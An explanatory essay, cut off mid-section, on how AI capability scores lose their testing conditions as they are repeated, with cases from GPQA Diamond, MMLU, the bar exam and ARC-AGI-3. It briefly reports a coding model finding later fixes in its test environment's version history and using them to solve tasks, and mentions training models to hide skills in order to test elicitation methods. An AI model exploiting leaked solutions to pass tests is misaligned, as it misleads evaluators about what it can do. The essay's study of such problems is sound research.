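# How AI capability results lose their context and come to be reported as properties of the model

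## What goes into an AI capability score

An AI capability score is a number, usually a percentage, that shows how well an AI system did on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and independent organisations run their own tests. Researchers, officials and the public base much of what they believe about the state of AI on these scores.

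To test a language model, someone has to phrase the question, choose the settings, decide how long the model may work, find an answer in its output, and mark it. The configuration is everything that affects the result other than the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training. A complete statement of a result therefore has the form "model M, under configuration C, scored X on test T", but people more often repeat it as "M can do Y". Context loss is the removal of the conditions that a reader would need to interpret the result correctly, and it can make a model look more or less capable than the test showed.

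### One question, from prompt to percentage

GPQA Diamond is a convenient test to follow because it is simple, with 198 graduate-level science questions and four options for each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, described the benchmarking process stage by stage in a newsletter post, *Why benchmarking is hard*.

The questions and options are the same for everyone, but the wording around them differs. Epoch AI compared four software packages for running the test and found a different prompt in each. The one from the research group EleutherAI ends with "Let's think step by step". The prompt in OpenAI's simple-evals also includes an instruction to think step by step, along with one to end on a line in a fixed form, the word "Answer" and a letter. Groq's openbench keeps the fixed last line but leaves out the instruction to think first. OpenAI's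 package for its gpt-oss models includes only an instruction to give the letter at the end. Some packages also send a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the question.

An evaluator may also put worked examples before the question. A test with five examples is called "5-shot", and one with no examples is called "zero-shot". The number of examples is a reporting convention, meaning a customary choice about how to compute or present a score. Sampling settings can also affect the score. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero it always picks the most likely token, which practitioners call greedy sampling. Default temperatures in the four packages range from 0 to 1.

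Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss at its high reasoning setting, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It reports that these differences were not statistically significant and that repeated runs of a single unchanged implementation vary by about as much. A score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 198} \approx 0.03$, or 3 points, so a 6-point gap between two runs is unremarkable.

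The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a news article about the post, gives the same range as variation "depending on configuration" but omits that it was not statistically significant. Without that context, a spread that chance could explain reads as an effect of the set-up.

Published scores on a test this simple are mostly reproducible. When Epoch AI compared developers' self-reported GPQA scores with its own runs, most agreed closely, and it concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. One exception is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed but cannot confirm how, because those who run benchmarks often do not report the prompt and temperature they used.

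### Budget and attempts

Another choice is how much text the model may produce. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and if they reach the limit first, there is no answer to mark. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) opens its discussion of evaluation with this problem, in which a model appears unable to do a task because the limit cuts its response short. According to Epoch AI, the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens per response for a proper GPQA Diamond run, but several companies that host it allow fewer.

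The effect of the token budget on scores varies a good deal from model to model. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study that tests models on Indian financial regulation, re-ran eleven models with the same 512-token budget after an earlier round with unequal limits. Ten models' scores moved by at most 4.2 points, some up and some down, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill's rose by 10.6. Five models also changed hosting route between the two rounds, so the changes cannot all be attributed to the budget, and the study does not settle on a single cause.

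Token budgets matter more on long tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens, compared with a typical published limit of about 64,000. On FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, they raised the limit from about 1 million to 10 million. Scores on both kept rising well past the usual limits, though the extra tokens helped less on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets, so a small fixed budget can understate their capabilities more than those of older models.

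This kind of work is called elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of through prompting, tools, budget or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what better elicitation would bring out. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used only simple, general techniques, so their curves are also a lower bound.

The number of attempts also varied. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In one condition the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. Repeated submission raised performance on every benchmark. "Solved" can therefore describe both a model that answered once and a model that kept submitting answers until the software confirmed that one was correct.

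### Harness, grader and human baseline

A model can answer a GPQA question without tools, but the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified require it to repair real software faults by opening files, editing them and running programs. It does this through a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, manages its memory and passes its actions to the test. (Epoch AI and many others call this a "scaffold".) Switching only the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15.

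Epoch AI advises that a plain standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that testers need the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. Both approaches are reasonable, and they give different scores. The argument in September 2026 over GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 was about harnesses. The set of tasks can also vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test infrastructure.

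The score also depends on how the answers are marked. For GPQA Diamond, a few lines of code usually search the output for a letter in the expected form. An answer in the wrong form scores zero, even if it is correct. Three older models in Epoch AI's collection averaged between 13% and 15%, below the 25% that blind guessing would earn, because they formatted their answers badly. Coding benchmarks instead run the model's program against a suite of tests. Other benchmarks use a second language model to mark the answers, and the choice of that model can noticeably change the score.

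Many results come with a human figure for comparison, which depends on who the people were and how long they had. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives the example of LongBench v2, a test of reading very long documents. The best model scored 57.7% and human experts scored 53.7%, but the experts had only 15 minutes, so the result shows only that the model did better than experts working under that time limit.

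### The same model from different hosts

Outsiders reach most models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. When a developer releases a model's weights, many companies can host it and sell access. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on several such models through different providers and kept everything else constant. The widest reported spread was for GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model. The Decoder read its scores off Epoch AI's chart as around 80% at Together and Fireworks and below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud.

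Technical failures mostly explain the lower score, which suggests a mediocre model when read alone. Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived, and others returned empty responses or cut them off early. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times, then counted it as wrong. It chose that rule to expose unreliable providers and does not use it for the scores on its public benchmarking pages. Fireworks' own API produced one of the best GLM-4.6 results, yet Fireworks is also on Epoch AI's list of error-prone providers for requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. A score below 40% here therefore reflects how requests were delivered on certain days, and very little about GLM-4.6's grasp of science.

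### Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 and MMLU

Several of these choices went into the headline result Google published when it launched its Gemini models on 6 December 2023. The result was on MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam of nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects that was then a standard way to compare language models. Google's product page listed scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, the largest of the new models, 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 89.8% for human experts. Google labeled the GPT-4 score as 5-shot and noted underneath that the prompting techniques differed.

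The testing procedures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra differed a lot. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, using five worked examples. Google's Gemini Team tested Ultra with its own procedure, uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought, which it describes in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023). The model answers each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agree, the majority answer counts. Otherwise, the procedure uses the model's greedy answer, given without written reasoning. The team set the threshold for agreement separately for each model, using held-out questions.

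The same report contains figures for both models under matched procedures.

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4, barely |
| 32 reasoned answers, no routing | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 |
| 32 reasoned answers with uncertainty routing | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra |

GPT-4 leads in three rows, though by almost nothing in one of them, and Ultra leads in the fourth by 2.7 points, so the order does reverse. The 3.6-point gap on the product page appears in no row because it compares Ultra's score from the bottom of the table with GPT-4's from the top. The comparison with people is even less robust. Ultra's unrounded 90.04% is about a quarter of a point above the human figure, but its scores under the other three procedures are 5 or 6 points below it.

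Routing helped Ultra a surprising amount. Its greedy answers and its 32-vote answers were about equally accurate, yet choosing between them scored 5 points higher than the better of the two. The routing rule must therefore have picked a correct greedy answer over a wrong vote on at least 5% of the questions. Agreement among Ultra's answers must have been a good signal of when to trust its written reasoning. For GPT-4, routing added nothing beyond the vote.

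Google's researchers also applied the procedure to GPT-4, with a threshold tuned for that model, and Ultra still scored higher. It is therefore fair to claim, as a point about elicitation, that Ultra can outscore GPT-4 on MMLU when both use this procedure. But Google's team devised the procedure, and the report describes no comparable search for one that would favour GPT-4. Customers also could not turn the procedure on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted Ultra's weaker 5-shot result in his commentary on the launch and wondered when such methods would reach the product.

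The claim gradually lost its qualifiers as it was repeated outside the technical report. The launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), called Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. It credited a "new benchmark approach", described as letting Gemini think more carefully, but did not mention 32 samples or a threshold. Another product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Ultra*, states the claim about human experts as a fact about the model and mentions no procedure.

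Nobody would use MMLU to decide such a comparison today. Stanford HAI reports that frontier models now match or exceed the human baseline on it. Rewording the prompt, it also reports, shifts MMLU scores by around 4% to 5%, more than any gap between Ultra and GPT-4 in the table. A benchmark is saturated when scores are too high to distinguish models. Even on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, little more than 4 points separated the top fifteen models in early 2026. Epoch AI now calls GPQA Diamond "clearly saturated" too.

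### Two other ways a score can mislead

Context loss differs from two faults that people often discuss together with it. One is a flawed test, with wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions or a broken environment. The other is contamination, where the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. If a score means what it seems to mean once the reader knows every condition under which the tester got it, the problem was lost context. A score from a flawed or contaminated test misleads even a reader who knows all those conditions.

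IQuest-Coder, a small coding model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench, but the test was flawed. According to The Decoder, a developer then found that the test environment contained the software's full version history, including later fixes, and the model had used it to look up the solutions.

Stanford HAI reports that a review found invalid questions at rates from 2% on a mathematics portion of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The 42% figure seems to have lost its context and may not be an error rate for the whole test. The chart labels the measure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of genuine errors among the 50 questions that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If it means that here, 42% describes only those 50 questions. A 42% error rate across all of GSM8K would also be hard to reconcile with other evidence, such as Gemini Ultra's score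 of 94.4% on the test.

The *Gemini* report also shows that a small amount of contamination can change a score. Google trained Ultra for a hundred extra steps on website extracts corresponding to the training questions of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Ultra's accuracy on the benchmark rose to 96.0% with one worked example. Google chose to report only a decontaminated result, 87.8% with ten examples. Its product page listed that 87.8% beside GPT-4's 95.3% without mentioning the decontamination, so someone who read only that page would think Ultra was well behind on common sense.

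## How a qualified result becomes an accepted fact

Gemini Ultra's 90% score appeared on a product page without the conditions stated in the technical report. Sociologists of science had described similar losses decades earlier, in hormone research, syphilis testing and missile guidance. Their accounts explain how a tentative result can come to be accepted as fact without anyone lying or making an obvious mistake. Sound knowledge comes about in much the same way, which raises the awkward question of how to distinguish it from a result that has merely lost its conditions.

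### Five types of statement

In the mid-1970s the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years at the Salk Institute in California, observing a laboratory that isolated brain hormones. He understood little of the chemistry, so he began sorting the sentences in the laboratory's papers by their grammar. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) distinguishes five types of statement, ranging roughly from speculation to what everybody knows. The last column of the table below shows one claim about AI in all five forms.

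| Type | Form | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture, often at the end of a paper or in private talk | GPT-4 might do well on a bar exam |
| 2 | A claim with a comment on the evidence for it | There is some evidence that GPT-4 does well on bar exams, but nobody has checked the essay marks |
| 3 | An assertion with its source attached | Researchers reported that GPT-4 scored about 297 on a bar exam |
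| 4 | A bare assertion, as in a textbook | GPT-4 passes the bar exam |
| 5 | An assumption that nobody bothers to state | A debate about which legal jobs will go first, in which everyone takes GPT-4's legal ability for granted |

Latour and Woolgar call the parts of a statement that surround its basic assertion "modalities", such as a name, a date, a "maybe", or a remark on how good the evidence is. They correspond to the conditions or qualifiers in the AI examples above. Without its modality, "the structure of GH.RH was reported to be X" becomes "the structure of GH.RH is X", a stronger claim about the same hormone.

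Type 5 statements are hard to notice because insiders never say them. In one conversation that Latour and Woolgar recorded, a scientist cited rats' behavior "in the grid test" as evidence, and a colleague from another field asked what a grid test was. The scientist stopped to explain, like a teacher, that a drugged rat stays put on a vertical wire mesh while an untreated one climbs down, then resumed his argument. Someone had once had to establish that this test worked, but by the time of the conversation, scientists in the field took it for granted.

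Statements also move back towards conjecture. A researcher described an assay without questioning whether it measured the right thing, and a colleague challenged that unspoken assumption by remarking that another hormone, melatonin, might be producing the effect. The researcher replied that he did not believe the melatonin data either. Latour and Woolgar describe much of laboratory life as a struggle of this kind, in which scientists try to get colleagues to repeat their claims without qualifications while rivals put the qualifications back.

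They also followed what happened to one of the laboratory's papers after publication. Between 1974 and 1977, 53 papers cited it 62 times. By their count, 31 stated its conclusion as fact in an introduction, four confirmed it with new data, and one raised doubts about a measurement. Most people who passed the result on therefore did not test whether it was true.

Grammar is an imperfect guide to how firmly readers believe a claim, as Latour and Woolgar admit. Depending on the context, adding a reference to a bare claim may weaken it by reminding readers that some person produced it, or strengthen it by giving it support. Counting the missing qualifiers in a text is therefore not enough by itself to measure that belief.

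### When the object seems to explain the statement

The laboratory had spent years on the structure of TRF, a substance that makes the pituitary gland release a hormone. While the structure was in dispute, there were only competing statements about it. According to Latour and Woolgar, when the dispute ended, the accepted statement split into a sentence about TRF and TRF itself, a substance in the world with that structure.

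In the inversion that followed, scientists began to treat the molecule as the reason anyone had made the statement, and they retold the years of argument as a search for something that had been there all along. Splitting and inversion hide the conditions of the work more thoroughly than a missing footnote could, because how scientists reached the result no longer seems to matter once they accept the object as real.

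AI results can go through the same two steps. A model scores well on a law exam, and people begin to speak of its legal ability. They then use that ability to explain the score, although the score may be their only evidence for the ability. The prompt and the marking scheme now seem incidental, and a writer who is short of space will leave them out.

Inversion can be reversed. Latour and Woolgar describe a peak on a chart that researchers attributed to a real substance on Tuesday and to an unreliable instrument on Wednesday. On Thursday a fresh batch of material gave what looked like the same peak, but on Friday the researchers again doubted that the substance existed. When a supposed object turns out to be a product of the procedure, scientists call it an artefact.

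Latour and Woolgar conclude that the "out-there-ness" of a fact is a consequence of scientific work and cannot explain why scientists came to accept it. Realists object that TRF had its structure before anybody looked. Readers can side with the realists and still use the account of how sentences change. They can also accept Latour and Woolgar's point that the finding that somatostatin (another hormone) blocks growth hormone holds in a distant hospital when that hospital has set up the same assay. An AI score also depends on the setup used to measure it, but the score is often passed on without that setup.

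### Who is certain

Ludwik Fleck, a physician and bacteriologist from Lwów, had worked on the same problem forty years earlier. His *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935), a study of the Wassermann test for syphilis, describes how findings come to seem more certain as they move from specialist journals to handbooks and then to popular accounts. In journals, researchers write tentatively and in their own name, and their findings stay tied to particular methods. Handbook compilers select from those papers and fit the findings into a system that practitioners are expected to accept. Popular accounts leave out the detail and the disputes and present a simple, vivid picture.

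Fleck also thought that experts pick up this certainty themselves, because outside their own speciality they are laypeople too and take their idea of what is settled from popular accounts. With a new AI model, the whole sequence can happen in a day, because the developer may publish the technical report, the announcement and the product page together, and journalists write from whichever is easiest to read.

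The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a more complicated pattern when he interviewed people involved with nuclear missile guidance systems for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Those who built and tested the systems knew the weak points and were fairly uncertain about their accuracy. People committed to the programme who only used the results, such as managers and military planners, were much more confident. Opponents of the missiles, and supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, were the most doubtful. MacKenzie drew uncertainty as a curve that dips in the middle and called the dip the "certainty trough".

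In AI, the builders would be the engineers who run evaluations, and the trough would hold the product managers, customers and officials who rely on the scores but did not produce them. This is a guess by analogy, and MacKenzie's curve is itself a sketch with no measured scale. The curve does improve on Fleck in one respect, because people far from the work are not always confident in it. Like salespeople promoting a good result, outsiders who distrust AI companies may leave out the conditions when they report a bad one.

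### What a failed test can show

In *Changing Order* (1985), Harry Collins identified a problem with negative results from his study of physicists who tried to detect gravitational waves. Around 1970 Joseph Weber reported signals from detectors made of large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but their null results counted against Weber only if their detectors could pick up gravitational waves. The physicists disagreed about whether there had been any waves strong enough to detect. They needed a good detector to settle that question, but they couldn't tell which detectors were good until it was settled. Collins called this circle the "experimenters' regress".

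When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have elicited that ability badly, with too small a budget, a clumsy harness or an unsuitable prompt. The tester can't know whether the elicitation was good enough without knowing what the model can do, which is what the test was meant to find out. This problem arises in practice. In the AI Security Institute's results, the same models solved more problems when McFadyen and colleagues let them use more tokens.

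The philosopher Allan Franklin argued against Collins that scientists can escape the circle by calibrating their instruments. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and showed that their detectors responded. Collins answered that this assumes the real signal resembles the artificial one. AI testers can run a comparable check by training a model to hide a skill they know it has, then seeing whether their methods recover it. If they do, a later failure to find a skill is more believable, though a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to bring out than one that training left half-formed.

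Success is easier to interpret than failure. Collins contrasted the wave detectors with a type of laser he had also studied, because anyone could see whether a newly built laser worked. If a model repairs the faulty program, and nobody leaked the solution, it can repair that program under at least one configuration. Failures, however many, don't give equal assurance that the model can't repair it under any configuration.

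### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known score from GPT-4's launch on 14 March 2023 is an example of a claim whose qualifiers were dropped and later restored. OpenAI announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. It has multiple-choice and written parts, with a maximum combined score of 400. Katz, Bommarito and Gao reported that GPT-4 scored approximately 297, above the pass mark everywhere that uses the exam. Even Arizona's high threshold is 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

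It is unclear who first converted the score of 297 into a percentile. According to the ABA Journal, the researchers said the score approaches the 90th percentile. Fast Company Middle East says that the researchers reported no percentile, that bar examiners do not release results as percentiles, and that OpenAI may have inferred the figure itself. Whoever converted the score had to compare it with other people's scores, and the percentile depended on which scores they used.

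The claim changed as institutions and news sites retold it. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) compares GPT-4 with "real-life bar exam takers" and omits that the exam was simulated. A sentence in Illinois Institute of Technology's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* gives GPT-4's score as 75% and the average as 68%, and places GPT-4 in the 90th percentile without naming a comparison group. The two scores appear to cover only the multiple-choice part. Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT-4 evaluation paper* contains nearly the same sentence but places GPT-4 in the top 15%. A post on the legal site JD Supra puts GPT-4 in the 90th percentile on both the multiple-choice and written parts. The web address of a Forbes article published on launch day describes GPT-4 as beating 90% of "lawyers trying to pass the bar", although most people who sit the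 exam are not lawyers yet.

The Stanford, Illinois and Bucerius pages announce the same result, and all three law schools have ties to the team that ran the test. Someone who came across the pages might think that three schools had reached the same finding separately. Latour and Woolgar observed that when scientists meet several similar statements, they stop thinking of any one author and start thinking of a thing in the world that all the statements describe. That is reasonable when the statements come from independent work, but these three came from a single test.

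GPT-4's bar exam score falls near the 90th percentile when compared with the scores of people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, and these repeat takers score well below test takers in general. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, estimated where the same score would fall in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
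|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | near the 90th percentile | |
| July test takers | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time test takers | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| People who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. A percentile is the share of a group that scored below a given mark, so it depends on the group as well as on GPT-4's score, and it has no definite meaning unless the group is named. The figures for first-time takers and for people who passed are also less certain than they look, because Martínez had to derive them from official summary data using statistical assumptions.

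He also reproduced the multiple-choice result but found problems with the grading of the written answers, which had not gone through the official marking process. When he varied the settings for the multiple-choice part, changing the temperature made no significant difference, but a prompt with worked examples and written-out reasoning did better than a plain one. His re-analysis restored the qualifiers about who the model was compared with, who marked the essays and how the questions were asked.

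The right comparison group depends on the question. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez recommending first-time takers as the fairest comparison, or people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. Someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 would have passed doesn't need a percentile. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected his lower estimate.

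The correction then lost its context too. Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024) put the lower estimates under a headline about general ability. Live Science wrote in its headline that GPT-4 "didn't even break the 70th percentile", without naming the comparison group. Neither headline mentions that 297 is a passing score in every jurisdiction that uses the exam, or that Martínez estimated GPT-4 did better than most first-time candidates. Live Science did keep one qualifier, "MIT research suggests", but it probably makes the claim more convincing, which is the ambiguity that Latour and Woolgar warned about.

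### Two measurements from medicine

Case histories like this one can be chosen to make a point, but two studies in the *British Medical Journal* measured the process. One looked at how scientists cite each other, and the other at how findings pass from papers to the news.

Steven Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) traces one medical belief through the 242 papers that addressed it and the 675 relevant citations between them. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. Among the few papers with primary data, the four that supported the belief received 94% of the citations to such data, while the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%.

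Greenberg found that reviews and other papers without relevant data multiplied the support for the belief until more than 220,000 chains of citation favoured it. Some hypotheses came to be treated as fact through citation alone, when one author wrote "may" and a later author cited the passage as a finding. He found the same distortions in funded grant proposals, which he obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Because he chose a belief he had reason to doubt, the study shows how far distortion can go in one literature, but not how common it is.

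For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined all 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal papers behind them, and 668 news stories that followed. They coded what each text claimed and counted a claim as exaggerated when it went beyond the journal paper.

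| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the universities' press releases, which the scientists had often approved, and journalists mostly passed it on. Sumner and colleagues also found little sign that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage, which suggests that universities would lose little by being careful.

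The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, although the journalists usually worked from them. It also measures exaggeration against the journal paper, so it does not count any overstatement in the paper itself. This second limit would be more serious for AI, where the primary document is often a company's report on its own product. The three law schools' bar-exam pages still fit the pattern that Sumner and colleagues found, because the comparison group was already missing before any independent journalist wrote about the result. Auditors of AI papers have since begun to count such omissions directly.

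### Capabilities as constructions

Several researchers have applied this tradition to AI benchmarks. In *Constructing Capabilities*, Grill (2024) proposes two ways to think about what a model can do. One is to see a capability as a "contested construction", because companies choose, run and publicise the tests that persuade people it exists. The other is to see it as a "situated accomplishment" that a user, a prompt, an interface and a model produce together on a particular occasion.

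Grill stresses that developers control much of the testing and have a financial interest in the results. They profit from a good result and lose from a bad one. An error in a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard, for example, took about 100 billion dollars off the company's value in a day. Grill also cites the Gemini launch, where Google listed MMLU under the heading "general", presenting a score on one exam as a broad capability before anyone outside the company had repeated it.

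Grill's second idea is closer to a tester's concerns. One ChatGPT user identified an illness that doctors had been unable to diagnose. The success was real, but it was specific to that user's description of those symptoms, and a different prompt about a different illness might produce nonsense. Someone who reports that "ChatGPT can diagnose illnesses" mentions the model but leaves out everything else that made the success possible.

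Commercial interest explains inflated claims better than deflated ones. Boing Boing had no AI product to sell, yet its headline left out the comparison groups, which appeared only in the abstract that the post quoted. Critics lose context too. In one small case, Grill's article compares Gemini Ultra's 90% with 86.4% for "ChatGPT", but Google's page gave that figure for GPT-4, and the free version of ChatGPT at the time ran on a weaker model. The article also doesn't mention that Google and OpenAI had used different prompting procedures, although that would have helped its argument.

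*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) extends the point from single scores to the benchmarks themselves. It describes a "naturalisation of 'ground truths'", in which a benchmark becomes so standard that people treat its output as the phenomenon. Its example is RealToxicityPrompts, which relies on an automatic scoring service called Perspective to decide which outputs are toxic. Developers use the benchmark as a routine safety check, and Perspective's debatable judgements come to define toxicity. In Latour and Woolgar's terms, the benchmark has reached type 5 and become equipment, like the grid test for rats.

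In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks help shape what models appear to be, and that later researchers come to take the benchmark designers' choices as natural. Johnson asked LaMDA, an early Google model, near-identical questions about the importance of family. Its answers diverged when the wording changed from "important" to "unimportant". A survey using only one wording would have made the model appear to have a stable opinion.

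*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks to school examinations. Researchers built benchmarks for their own use, but buyers, investors and officials now use them to select models, much as employers use grades. A grade is useful to an employer because it saves looking at the exam itself, and a leaderboard score is convenient for the same reason. The paper's experiment concerns contamination and does not test this claim about institutions. Much of this literature also leaves such claims untested, offering well-chosen examples and a persuasive mechanism but very little like the counts by Greenberg or by Sumner and colleagues.

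### When a qualifier can safely go

A missing qualifier is not by itself a fault, because scientists have to drop qualifiers from true results too. A paper that restated the conditions of every finding it relied on would be unreadable, and a field that took nothing for granted could not build on its own work. The 31 borrowings that Latour and Woolgar counted may all have been justified. The claim about the structure of TRF lost its qualifiers because rival groups had challenged it and failed to refute it.

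Leaving out a condition matters only if that condition changes the result. "Water boils at 100 °C" leaves out who measured it, in which laboratory and with what thermometer, and a cook doesn't need to know any of these. It also leaves out the air pressure, which does matter, because water boils at a noticeably lower temperature high in the mountains. Readers can't tell from the statement which omissions matter unless they have varied the conditions.

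This suggests a rough test for whether a report can omit a condition. Let $r(c)$ be the result under the tester's condition $c$, and let $c'$ be a condition that a reader might assume instead. The report can omit $c$ if $|r(c) - r(c')|$ is too small to affect the reader's conclusion for every plausible $c'$. Epoch AI found that prompt wording and temperature had no significant effect on one model's GPQA Diamond score, so for most purposes a report of that score can omit them. Changing the harness moved another model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, so a report of that score has to name the harness. On the bar exam, temperature made no significant difference, but the choice of comparison group moved the percentile by about 40 points.

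Whether a writer can leave out a condition depends on what the reader wants to know. A three-point difference hardly matters to someone asking whether a model can handle graduate-level science questions, but it is decisive for someone asking which of two models is better, as the reversal between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 showed. A writer who drops a condition is therefore guessing what the reader wants to know. Some properties, such as fragility, are defined by what happens under certain conditions, so a full statement of them must always include those conditions.

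*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) uses the term "evaluation contract" for an evaluation's materials, task, scoring, permitted inferences and definition of failure. "Standing substitution" occurs when someone uses a genuine pass under that contract as the main support for a stronger claim, adds no evidence to match, and omits the original limits. For example, passing a test suite does not show that code is safe to release.

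Jing contrasts this with a "warranted elevation of standing", where the stronger claim comes with new material, independent review and an argument connecting it to the earlier result. Jing is writing about scholarship in the humanities and presents no measurements, but the contrast fits the cases here. TRF's structure became an accepted fact through years of dispute, whereas "GPT-4 beats 90% of lawyers" became one through repetition.

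A claim about a new model spreads faster than anyone can check it. Martínez posted the first version of his re-analysis on 18 May 2023, nine weeks after GPT-4's launch, and the journal version appeared in March 2024. During those nine weeks, a careful reader could have seen that the percentile came without a comparison group, but would have had to look up scores from different sittings to know whether the omission made a difference of 2 points or 40.

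## GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published results from its tests of the model with two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. The effect of the harness was therefore public from launch day, but people still repeated the 99.9% figure without mentioning the harness.

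OpenAI itself had drawn attention to the problem five weeks earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that they were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored only 7.8% on the test's simple-looking puzzle games, because it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed. They concluded that the testing software caused much of the poor result.

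### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps score

The games are turn-based and take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones build on what the player learned in the earlier ones. ARC Prize released 25 games as a public demonstration and keeps 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models.

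Finishing a level does not guarantee a good score, because the benchmark also measures how many actions the player needed. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, prints a slightly different formula that caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%. But its text gives the maximum as 115%, and *VISTA* (2026), a paper about another harness for these games, gives the official scorer's formula in the form above.

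Later levels count for more, and a game's total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model finished. The benchmark score is the average over all the games, not the percentage of games solved. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing as efficiently as people but leaving many of the harder levels unfinished.

The human figures also depend on how they were measured. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The paper's abstract contrasts humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems that score below 1%. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people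 finished, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate uses the same scale as the models' scores.

### Two settings

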